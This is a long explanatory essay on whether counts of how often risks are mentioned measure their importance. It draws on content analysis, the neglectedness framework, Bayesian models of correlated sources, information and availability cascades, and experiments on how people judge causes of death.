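# Does counting how often a risk is mentioned tell us how important it is?

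## What is counted, and what importance means

Counting mentions is a common way to measure how much attention a risk receives. An analyst searches a collection of texts, such as newspapers, scientific papers or government strategies, for the names of several risks and reports how often each one appears. Funders and officials then use the counts to decide which risks deserve their attention. Some conclude that a risk must matter if many people write about it. Others look for risks that hardly anyone writes about, because they think new work would help most there.

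Social scientists call this method content analysis. Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, an introduction to the field's early papers, reports that counting frequencies was its practitioners' main activity in the 1930s and 1940s. In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who directed wartime research on communications, made the fairly modest claim that counts give insight into other people's lives by "showing us what has come to their attention". So the count started out as a measure of attention. Whether an analyst can also read it as a measure of danger depends on what she counted and what she means by "important".

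### The kinds of count

The simplest measure is the mention count, the number of times a risk appears in a body of text. Suppose 100 government reports contain the word "pandemic" 400 times in total. All 400 could be in a single pandemic plan, or each report could have four. Analysts distinguish these cases by using the document share, the percentage of documents that mention the risk at least once. It is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. Document share measures how widely a topic has spread through a collection, but not how deeply each document covers it. A report that lists pandemics in half a sentence adds as much to the share as a plan devoted to them.

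Search engines also use the number of documents containing a term, but there a high number lowers the term's weight. The computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed this in 1972. Robertson, reviewing the idea in 2004, explains that a term found in many documents does little to tell one document from another. The weight is usually log(*N*/*n*) for a term that occurs in *n* of *N* documents, so a term that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero. If every report in a collection mentions climate change, the words "climate change" get a weight of zero however dangerous climate change is, because they don't help anyone find a particular report.

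Counting papers *on* a topic differs from counting mentions because somebody has to decide what each paper is about. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) did this in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* for risks that could kill a significant fraction of humanity or end it. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and got 3,437 results. They grouped the documents by shared references, and removed those that shared too few with the rest, as well as groups that used the words for something else, such as a patient's illness. Their review covers the remaining 1,105 documents, about a third of the results.

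The search also missed a lot. Jehn and colleagues say that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the two terms. Nuclear war didn't form its own cluster, though scholars have studied it for about as long as they have studied man-made climate change. Presumably most of them don't need the phrase "existential risk" to write about it.

Another measure is the citation count, the number of later works that refer to a given work. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists the works that cite Bostrom (2013), *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a philosophy paper on threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. The list includes an article on asteroid risk, a paper on population policy, and a discussion paper on the "strategic ambiguity" of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good).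 Each adds one to the total, whether its author builds on Bostrom, disputes him or cites him in passing. The total directly measures how often later authors found a use for the paper, in the publications the database covers.

All of these numbers also depend on what the analyst includes in a topic. Bernard Berelson, an early textbook author, wrote, "Content analysis stands or falls by its categories" (quoted in Franzosi). An analyst who counts "data breach" and "cyberattack" separately will find two middling topics, while a colleague who combines them will find one large topic. The total number of articles matters too, since 50 articles about floods are a lot out of 500 but very few out of 50,000.

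### Three meanings of importance

"Important" is just as ambiguous. It can mean expected harm, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over outcomes. For example, a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year. It can also mean the value of all the work on a risk, which is the harm that work prevents compared with nobody working on it. Or it can mean marginal value, which is the harm avoided by adding one more unit of work, such as one researcher for a year. Someone with a single grant to give mostly needs to know the marginal value.

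These can come apart completely. The numbers below are invented, and the expected deaths are those that remain with the present researchers at work.

| Risk | Yearly chance and death toll | Expected deaths per year | Researchers now | Deaths per year that all of them avoid | Deaths that one more researcher would avoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% chance of 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 4 |
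| B | 50% chance of 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| C | 10% chance of 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 200 | 30 |

The risks rank A, B, C by expected harm; B, C, A by the value of all the work on them; and C, A, B by marginal value. Each risk comes first on one measure and last on another. The rankings differ for ordinary reasons. Risk A is terrible but hard to do much about, B has a large and successful field that has already made the easy gains, and C is smaller and hardly anyone works on it.

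Tractability and neglectedness help explain the gap between expected harm and marginal value. Tractability is how much of a problem a given amount of work would solve. Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to what it could usefully absorb. Both belong to a framework for choosing among causes. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Holden Karnofsky first developed the framework around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores problems on how good it would be to solve the whole problem, what fraction of it a doubling of resources would solve, and how many resources it already has. Multiplying these factors together in the right units gives the good done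 per extra person or dollar. *Evaluation Frameworks*, a 2016 essay, points out that the factors are only a proxy for the true marginal impact, which is what a donor wants to know.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so the thousandth researcher usually finds less to do than the tenth. 80,000 Hours give the example of mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective but less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously. They add that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, for instance because they don't value the people a solution would help.

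Ageing is a hard case under this condition. By their figures, it lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on its physical causes. But many scientists avoid the problem because they believe it is very hard to solve, which is a good reason. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours and effective altruists generally give neglectedness too much weight, with very little justification. Whether or not that is right, ageing shows that a shortage of researchers doesn't by itself mean there is an opportunity.

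### Two opposite inferences

People conclude from counts that often-mentioned risks are important, but also that rarely mentioned risks are neglected.

Suppose every researcher in the table writes three papers a year. Risk A then gets 60 papers, B gets 3,000 and C gets 15. A reader who takes frequent mention as a sign of importance will pick B. That is correct if importance means the value of all the work, but wrong if it means expected harm or marginal value. A reader who looks for neglect will pick C, which is right in this case because one more researcher does the most good there. But if C were intractable, so that one more researcher would avoid a tenth of a death instead of 30, she would still pick C because the paper count would still be 15.

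A topic is neglected if it gets less attention than it should. A count of mentions measures only how much attention it gets, so inferring neglect from rarity requires a separate estimate of the topic's importance. We would also expect few mentions of a trivial topic. Hardly anyone publishes on the danger of falling pianos, for example, and nobody considers this a gap in the literature.

Even a good estimate of a risk's harm doesn't show how much an extra researcher could reduce it. Risk A has the fewest papers relative to its expected deaths, with 6 per 1,000 deaths compared with 15 for C and 750 for B. But in the original table, an extra researcher prevents more than seven times as many deaths by working on C as by working on A, because A is much harder to reduce.

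Bostrom made a well-known argument from how rarely academic papers mention human extinction. His paper has a bar chart titled "Academic prioritisation", which shows how many papers the research catalogue Scopus listed in August 2012 for "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". The chart's scale runs to 1,000 and it gives no exact totals, but human extinction has the fewest papers. Bostrom finds it striking how little academic attention existential risks have received compared with "other topics that are less important".

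The argument that existential risk is neglected depends on the words "less important", which rest on the paper's other arguments rather than on the chart. The paper argues that reducing existential risk is a dominant priority on many moral theories and a very important one on many others, largely because of the number of people who could live in the future. This provides the estimate of importance that the argument needs, independent of the chart. A reader who rejects that estimate can accept all the chart's figures without concluding that existential risk is neglected.

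The chart counted papers matching a phrase, so it would leave out a paper on asteroid impacts or nuclear winter that never says "human extinction". Bostrom concedes in a note that much academic literature bears on individual existential risks, and that only treatments of existential risk as such are rare. People often retell the comparison more broadly, as when the news site Vox quoted his colleague Anders Sandberg as saying that there were more papers on dung beetles than on "the fate of H. sapiens".

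A forum post of February 2019, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, tried to answer that question by searching Google Scholar for publications since 2018. Dung beetles got 1,830 results and "human extinction" got 449. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" as alternative search terms raised the 449 to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding entries that were bare citations cut the beetle results to 1,080 but hardly changed the risk results, which put the risk search ahead. Checking a sample of the papers reversed the order again, because all the beetle papers in the sample were about beetles, while many of the risk papers had nothing to do with risks to humanity.

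The modest version of Bostrom's claim still holds, since few academics wrote about human extinction as such in 2012 or 2018. But that doesn't show that little work went into preventing it. According to a guess in the forum post, people outside academia, including governments, spend far more on human extinction than on dung beetles. 80,000 Hours similarly says that most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research that isn't aimed at ageing, which it calls indirect effort. It measures neglectedness by annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, not by the number of papers.

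Bostrom offers two kinds of reason why academics wrote so little about extinction risks. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. That is a bad reason for neglect, and it favours more work. He also says that the biggest risks don't suit ready-made scientific methods, which is closer to a problem of tractability.

### What would make a count a valid measure

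Psychologists have long debated when a test, such as a questionnaire for intelligence or anxiety, measures what its users say it measures. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because warmth makes the mercury expand. They contrast this causal view with the prevailing theory of the time, which put more weight on correlation.

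This suggests two checks for a mention count. First, it should rank risks in roughly the same order as an independent measure of harm, such as deaths in official registers. (Statisticians measure this agreement with a rank correlation, a number from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.) Second, the count should change when the harm changes, because agreement at one moment can be luck or habit. If newspapers keep covering a disease at the old rate after a vaccine has nearly wiped it out, the earlier match between coverage and deaths meant less than it seemed to.

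A count of mentions passes these checks fairly easily as a measure of attention, because more attention to a topic causes more text about it. It measures harm less directly, because a growing danger raises the count only if somebody notices it and authors write about it in the words that the analyst searches for.

In figures from Jehn and colleagues, the number of new documents on pandemics rose in 2020, as it should if the measure responds to harm. In every other cluster, including artificial intelligence and climate change, the yearly number fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that this happened because researchers switched to COVID-19. It doesn't imply that the other dangers had stopped growing that year. Risks compete for the same authors' time, so the count for one risk can fall because a different risk got worse.

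The long-run trend is also hard to interpret. The literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The danger may have grown too, but the field also gained new research institutes and popular books over the same years. The term "global catastrophic risk" had only come into use in 2008. A count can also rise while the gravest dangers stay as neglected as before. Bostrom worried that new money for existential risk might go to relatively minor risks that established disciplines can study with familiar methods.

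Different kinds of evidence test different steps in the inference from how often a risk is mentioned to how important it is. Probability theory shows when a hundred mentions are stronger evidence than one, which depends largely on whether the writers judged independently. Experiments on people test how frequent exposure to something affects their beliefs about how common or likely it is. Citation networks show whether the works supporting a claim contain data of their own. The most direct tests compare counts with measured harm, for instance the number of research papers on each disease with the years of healthy life lost to it, or the number of news articles with the number of deaths. No such record exists for the most severe AI risks, because the harm is in the future if it happens at all. Counts of those risks have to be compared with experts' estimates instead, and the experts have read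 many of the same documents that the analysts count.

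## When a count carries information: the theory

### Independent reports

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a risk is important, meaning that its expected harm exceeds some threshold. She has documents whose authors each investigated the question independently. Suppose each document mentions the risk with a hypothetical probability of 0.6 if it is important and 0.4 if it isn't. Authors sometimes mention unimportant risks because they make mistakes and tend to write long lists.

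Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, one mention multiplies the odds that the risk is important by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This is weak evidence, but independent mentions compound. Two multiply the odds by 2.25, and ten multiply them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Ten mentions would raise an analyst's probability that the risk is important from 10% to roughly 86%. So a count can be very informative even if each author does only a little better than a coin toss.

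Documents that leave the risk out are also evidence. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which cancels one mention. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of how people learn from each other's choices, points out that when opposing signals are equally strong, only the difference between their numbers matters. Ten mentions in ten documents multiply the odds by 58, ten in twenty leave them unchanged, and ten in thirty divide them by 58.

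Silence is usually weaker evidence than this, because most documents have no room for most risks. Suppose a document mentions the risk with probability 3% if it is important and 2% if it isn't. A mention still multiplies the odds that the risk is important by 1.5, but a silent document multiplies them by only about 0.99. Ten mentions in 100 documents then raise the odds by a factor of about 23. Ten mentions in 1,000 documents lower them by a factor of about 450, because each of the 990 silent documents lowers them slightly. The odds stay the same if around 2.5% of the documents mention the risk. A reader who knows the analyst's count but not how many documents she searched can't tell whether to raise or lower the odds.

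He also needs to know how often such documents would mention the risk in each case. If scholars of nuclear war would leave out the phrase "existential risk" however great the danger was, its absence is not evidence about the size of the danger. A mention is equally uninformative if every author lists the risk out of habit. The share of documents that mention the risk suits this calculation better than the total number of mentions, because an author who repeats herself hasn't looked into the question again.

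### Correlated reports

Authors tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same papers and use the same data. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) examines how much information is lost this way. In its model, sources estimate the same unknown quantity with correlated errors. Clemen and Winkler asked how many independent sources would give the same precision as the correlated ones.

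The simplest case has *n* equally accurate sources, with the same correlation *r* between the errors of every pair. If one estimate has an error variance of *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of *v*/*n*. With correlated errors the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because averaging doesn't remove the part of the error that the sources share. Setting this equal to the variance of *m* independent sources and solving for *m* gives the effective number of sources:

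*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation *r* | 10 sources count as | 65 sources count as | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 65 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler call such upper bounds "remarkably low". With a correlation of 0.3, the second source adds about half as much information as an independent source would, and the tenth adds about a twentieth as much. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a later paper on agreement among judges, concludes that in many cases it isn't worth consulting many experts. It also notes that agreement varies a lot between fields of expertise, so an analyst can't use one value of *r* everywhere.

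Shared information is one source of correlation, and *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision maker should pool the opinions of experts whose information overlaps. Suppose two analysts each report the average of ten measurements, six of which they share. Together they have 14 different measurements, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula, the two reports are worth 1.25 independent ones, or 12.5 measurements. A reader who sees only the averages loses the other 1.5 because she can't avoid counting the shared measurements twice.

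We can use the effective number to roughly correct the earlier calculation. Ten mentions with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.7 independent ones, and 1.5 to the power of 2.7 is about 3. The odds therefore rise by a factor of about 3 instead of 58, and the analyst who started at 10% ends up at 25%. Sixty-five mentions would raise the odds by a factor of about 280 billion if the authors were independent, but by a factor of less than 4 with a correlation of 0.3.

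This is only an approximation, because the formula applies to numerical estimates and a mention is a yes or a no. The result also depends on how authors copy, not just how much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten authors copy one source and a 70% chance that none of them do. The correlation is 0.3, but ten mentions out of ten multiply the odds by only 1.5, no more than a single mention would. Independent authors are so unlikely to be unanimous that unanimity almost always means they copied. If instead each author separately has a 55% chance of copying the common source, the correlation is still 0.3, but ten mentions multiply the odds by 4.8. I would treat 3 as a reasonable but imprecise middle value.

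### Information cascades

Reports can also become correlated even when every author starts with independent evidence, because the authors watch each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt some behaviour, but it fits authors who publish in turn and decide whether to list a risk as important.

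The risk has a 50% chance of being important. Each author has private evidence about whether it is, and that evidence is correct 70% of the time. Each author also sees which earlier authors listed the risk, but not what evidence they had. All the authors want to be right and gain nothing by conforming.

Ann publishes first. She has only her own evidence, so she lists the risk if her evidence points to danger and omits it otherwise. Later authors can therefore tell which way her evidence pointed.

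Bob chooses next. If his evidence agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob both listed the risk. Carol knows that Ann's evidence pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did, although he may have tossed a coin. The probability that both would list it is 59.5% if the risk is important and 19.5% if it isn't, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that it is. If Carol's own evidence pointed to safety, it would divide those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which would still leave them at 1.3 to 1 in favour, so she lists the risk whatever her evidence shows.

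Dan, the fourth author, realises that Carol would have listed the risk in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in exactly her position and does the same, as does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. (If Ann and Bob had both omitted the risk, everyone after them would have omitted it too. If they had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled and Carol would have started afresh, like Ann.)

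After two authors, there is a 59.5% chance of a cascade on the right answer, a 19.5% chance of one on the wrong answer, and a 21% chance that the process starts again. If the process repeats until a cascade forms, the cascade is right about 75% of the time. The chance that no cascade has formed after ten authors is 0.04%.

A quarter of these cascades settle on the wrong answer, however many people follow. If the first two authors list the risk and 2,000 more do the same, a reader who understands the process should still put the odds at 3 to 1 that they are right. The authors gain little from watching each other, because a lone author using her own evidence would be right 70% of the time. If 25 authors judged separately and published together, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Authors in a cascade have their own evidence too, but most of it doesn't affect what they write.

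The order of publication can determine how often a risk is mentioned. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in their 2021 survey with four signals, two in favour of adopting and two against. Everybody adopts if the favourable signals come first, and everybody rejects if the unfavourable ones do. If adopting meant mentioning a risk, a later count would find that nearly everyone mentioned it or that almost nobody did, from the same evidence.

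Later authors do worse if the first author is slightly better informed than they are, because Bob then defers to her even when his evidence disagrees, and the whole literature rests on her evidence alone. According to the 2021 survey, judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still use a similar order. This keeps junior judges from simply following senior ones. Publishing has no such rule, so a prominent institute's list of risks may well come out first.

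### What breaks a cascade

Cascades are fragile because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. In the example, suppose someone publishes one piece of new evidence against the risk, as reliable as one author's private evidence. The odds fall from 3 to 1.3, and the next author goes back to using her own evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that public evidence slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade even after millions of people have conformed. A later author can also break it if she has much better evidence or trusts her own evidence too much.

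Regular releases of public evidence make people more likely to end up in the correct cascade. In calculations where private signals are right 75% of the time, 81% of people end up in the correct cascade without any public releases. One release per 1,000 people on average raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. But weak public evidence at the very beginning can do harm, because it may start a cascade before anyone has revealed their private information. The 1992 paper suggests that sketchy early reports on the benefits of oat bran may have done this.

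A count can reverse within a few years. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, the share who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible case of a wrong cascade that corrected itself. But people may just have tried the corn and disliked it, which requires no cascade.

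Because cascades are fragile, a count can fail the second check from the previous section, that it should change when the harm does. In an example from the 2021 survey, a cascade has formed and, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the right answer changes. That possibility is enough to make the next person use her own signal. The group then switches to the opposite behaviour with a probability of a little over 9%, nearly twice the chance that the right answer has changed. So mentions may rise or fall even when the danger hasn't changed.

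### How far the model applies

The extreme results depend on authors having only two choices. If they could pick from a continuous range and adjusted their choices to fit their evidence, each choice would reveal some of that evidence and learning would continue. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of intermediate numbers of choices. With signals that are right 70% of the time, going from three choices to five cuts the typical error of the final consensus from 0.5 to below 0.2, on a scale where the truth is either 0 or 1. With signals that are right only 51% of the time, going from three choices to 49 makes no difference. For documents about risks, this suggests that a stated probability is more informative than a place on a list, at least when the author has decent evidence, and that an analyst who counts mentions loses this extra information by reducing each probability to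 a yes or no.

Wrong cascades also can't last forever if some people occasionally receive arbitrarily strong evidence, because one of them will eventually have enough evidence to go against the crowd. But the survey notes that learning may still be extremely slow, and that an observer might be unable to distinguish slow learning from learning that has stopped.

Another objection is that real authors publish more than once and keep gathering evidence. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) models people who receive a new private signal in every period and see everyone's past actions. They eventually learn the truth, but slowly. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size whose members see only each other's actions learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals. A wrong early consensus can persist long after every member's own evidence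 contradicts it, because each person takes the others' conformity as evidence. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) extends the result to any network of observers and any strategies. Some member always learns no faster than a fixed limit, however many people there are.

A stronger objection is that documents contain reasons. Carol ignores her evidence because she can see what Ann and Bob chose but not why. If they had published their data, she could have added hers to theirs, and the group would eventually have reached the right answer. So the cascade model fits documents that only name risks, such as strategy papers and introductory lists, better than studies that report new measurements. Experiments and observation are needed to find out how people behave in laboratory versions of the game and how often real citations lead back to data.

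### Reputation and publicity

Everyone in the cascade model is sincere. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added a reputational cascade, in which people try to win approval or avoid blame by endorsing claims they don't believe. Suppose two residents say a waste dump is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees aloud so that nobody will call him callous. A fourth hears three neighbours call the dump dangerous, doesn't know that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely worried.

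An availability cascade combines this with an information cascade and the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, so they talk about it more, and doubts become harder to hear. Activists, politicians and companies can set off a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein call those who try "availability entrepreneurs", though many of them sincerely believe the danger is real.

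Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report residents' fears. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised petitions and protests, and once took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. The authorities relocated 239 families and later another 700. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites, and by 1987 Americans ranked such sites first among environmental problems. Yet a panel that reviewed the evidence in 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, and Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that it was still unproven that the site had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

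This case shows how news coverage, protest and official action can reinforce each other while the evidence of harm stays weak. But Kuran and Sunstein chose it because it fits their argument, so it can't show how common such episodes are. Weak evidence of harm also doesn't prove safety, and federal officials had been drafting a waste law before the coverage began.

Publicity can also make one source look like many. Kuran and Sunstein describe the stories about suicide that American media run every Christmas, even though the suicide rate isn't unusually high then. Reporters get their information from suicide hotlines, which raise money most easily in December. Someone who counted the articles would see a peak around Christmas and might wrongly conclude that the risk of suicide rises then.

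Social pressure to mention a risk makes each mention less informative. Suppose that half of the authors in the earlier example, who mention a risk with probability 0.6 if it is important and 0.4 if it isn't, now mention it regardless, to be safe. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.7. A mention then multiplies the odds that the risk is important by only 1.14, and ten independent mentions multiply them by less than 4 instead of 58. A document that omits the risk still multiplies the odds by two thirds, because only an author who speaks her mind would leave it out, so one omission now cancels about three mentions.

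Pressure can also discourage mentions. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a society that treats people who warn about global warming as fanatics, so worried people keep quiet. If half the authors stay silent whatever they believe, a mention keeps its full value of 1.5, but silence is very weak evidence. The analyst therefore has to know which opinion people were under pressure not to express, and she can't learn that from her count.

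### Counts and the allocation of research

Even if every mention were independent and sincere, the count would establish only that a risk is harmful. The value of additional work on the risk also depends on how many people are already working on it.

In a simple model, *n* people working on a risk avoid a total harm of *H* · *t* · ln(*n*), where *H* is the expected harm, *t* is tractability and ln is the natural logarithm. Because returns are logarithmic, every doubling of the workforce avoids the same additional harm. If *t* is 0.1, this is about 7% of *H*, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The marginal value of one more person is the slope of this curve, *H* · *t*/*n*.

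Suppose two risks, X and Y, both have a tractability of 0.1. X has an expected harm of 100 and 200 people working on it, so one more person avoids 100 × 0.1/200 = 0.05 units of harm. Y has an expected harm of 40 and 20 people working on it, so one more person avoids 40 × 0.1/20 = 0.2 units. If everyone publishes at the same rate, X has ten times as many papers as Y. X also has two and a half times the expected harm, but a new researcher avoids four times as much harm by working on Y.

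A planner who could move people freely would shift them from X to Y until the marginal values were equal. That happens when *n* is proportional to *H* · *t*, which here is about 157 people on X and 63 on Y. One more person would then avoid about 0.064 units of harm on either risk. The move avoids about 2.2 more units of harm in total.

In a field with this ideal allocation and the same output per person everywhere, the number of papers would track *H* · *t*, importance times tractability. This is the best case for reading counts as a measure of importance, and it is fairly weak. Because the count combines harm and tractability, a risk with many papers may be only moderately harmful but easy to reduce. The count is also no use in choosing the next grant, since the marginal value is the same for every risk, however often it is mentioned. And checking that the field is well allocated requires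 estimates of *H* and *t* for each risk, which would make the count unnecessary.

The assumption of logarithmic returns fails when *n* is very small or very large. As *n* approaches zero, the formula gives the first researcher an almost unlimited marginal value. In practice, a lone researcher may achieve nothing without a laboratory, data or colleagues, so returns can rise before they fall. For very large *n*, the calculated harm avoided exceeds *H*, the total harm there is. With a tractability of 0.1, this happens once about 22,000 people are at work. The formula also fits badly where a problem has a threshold. An unfinished vaccine protects nobody, and once a good one exists, more research on it may add little.

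Research output doesn't always follow a logarithm in the middle range either. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* examined highly successful researchers at a leading American institution and found that 1% more funding went with about 0.33% more papers, an elasticity of 0.33, while the papers' average quality fell somewhat. A constant elasticity implies a power law, under which doubling the funding raises output by about 26% at any scale. If harm avoided followed the same law, the best allocation would give X nearly four times as many people as Y, instead of two and a half times. This is only an illustration, because papers aren't harm avoided, but it means that counts could exaggerate the differences between risks even in a perfectly run field.

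## Experiments on how people judge what they hear often

The learning models in the previous section describe readers who can work out how much weight each report deserves. Real readers have to judge quickly and from memory, and psychologists have spent fifty years testing how well they do it.

### Ease of recall

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman introduced the availability heuristic, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They tested it in ten studies with about 1,500 people, mostly students and school pupils. In the best-known study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it appears first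 twice as often as third. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, such as "acknowledge", and people seem to have mistaken this ease for frequency.

In another of the studies, listeners heard a recording of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 out of 99 listeners wrongly said that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list. Other listeners, asked to write down the names they remembered, recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Each name had come up once, so the listeners' sense of how often they had heard men's or women's names depended on what they already knew.

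The letter result has replicated well. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a 2016 project, Many Labs 3, repeated the task with about 2,900 people and found the same error, averaging half a standard deviation.

The explanation, ease of recall, is less secure than the result. Tversky and Kahneman picked their letters from the eight consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Most consonants are more common as the first letter, so someone who assumed this was true of all of them would get every question in the study wrong without trying to recall any words. Later psychologists tried to test ease of recall directly. They asked people for so many examples of something that the last ones came slowly, and expected them to conclude that it was rare. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues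 that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, can fully explain the 200 significant findings in this literature. The only registered replication fits that conclusion.

### Judged and actual causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested how well people judge the frequency of real risks, using 41 causes of death in the United States that ranged from smallpox, which killed nobody, to heart disease. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, saw 106 pairs of causes and said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American. The students were right 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some striking mistakes. For example,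 strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes.

In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the average estimates from the group that heard about car accidents:

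| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The estimates contain a lot of information about the true frequencies. Their correlation with the official figures was 0.89 on a logarithmic scale, and the other group's was 0.91. But the causes differed in frequency by a factor of more than 800,000, and Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that over such a range even very rough knowledge produces a high correlation. An example of such knowledge is that lightning kills fewer people than cancer.

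People made two kinds of error in these estimates. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, so they judged that heart disease killed 68 times as many people as botulism, when it actually killed 369,000 times as many. They also overestimated some causes relative to others that were about as common. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but they estimated that tornadoes killed more than five times as many. They also estimated that homicide killed four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed twice as many as homicide. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people exaggerate dramatic deaths and overlook "quiet killers", probably because newspapers report the dramatic ones and readers remember them. Explaining these biases and asking people to avoid them didn't help.

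People's estimates of the absolute number of deaths were also fairly arbitrary. The group given 50,000 car deaths as a starting point made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, although the two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.98. People agreed closely about which causes were more common but had little idea how many deaths each one caused. Expected harm depends on the number of deaths, so an agreed ranking of risks is less useful than it looks.

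### Personal acquaintances and the news

When people judge a risk, they may remember an uncle's heart attack, a murder on the evening news or a feeling of dread. Lichtenstein's study couldn't separate the effects of these memories well.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested whether people judge how common a risk is by the cases they can recall or by how familiar its name is. They showed 110 students in Berlin pairs of causes of death, types of cancer or infectious diseases, and the students chose the more frequent one in each pair. To measure recall, the researchers had asked other people how many cases of each they could remember among family, friends and acquaintances. To measure familiarity, they counted how often each risk appeared in a 1.2-billion-word archive of German texts, so in effect they tested whether people judge risks by how often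 they are mentioned.

Cases among the students' acquaintances predicted their choices better than press mentions did for causes of death and for infections, but press mentions predicted best for cancers. A model in which people know the frequencies roughly, with their estimates pulled somewhat towards the average, predicted the choices about as well as the model based on acquaintances. The students may therefore not have been recalling cases at all.

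Press mentions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with actual frequency for the mixed causes of death, but only 0.44 for cancers and 0.23 for infections. Counts from the same archive could therefore be a much better guide to the frequency of some sets of risks than others.

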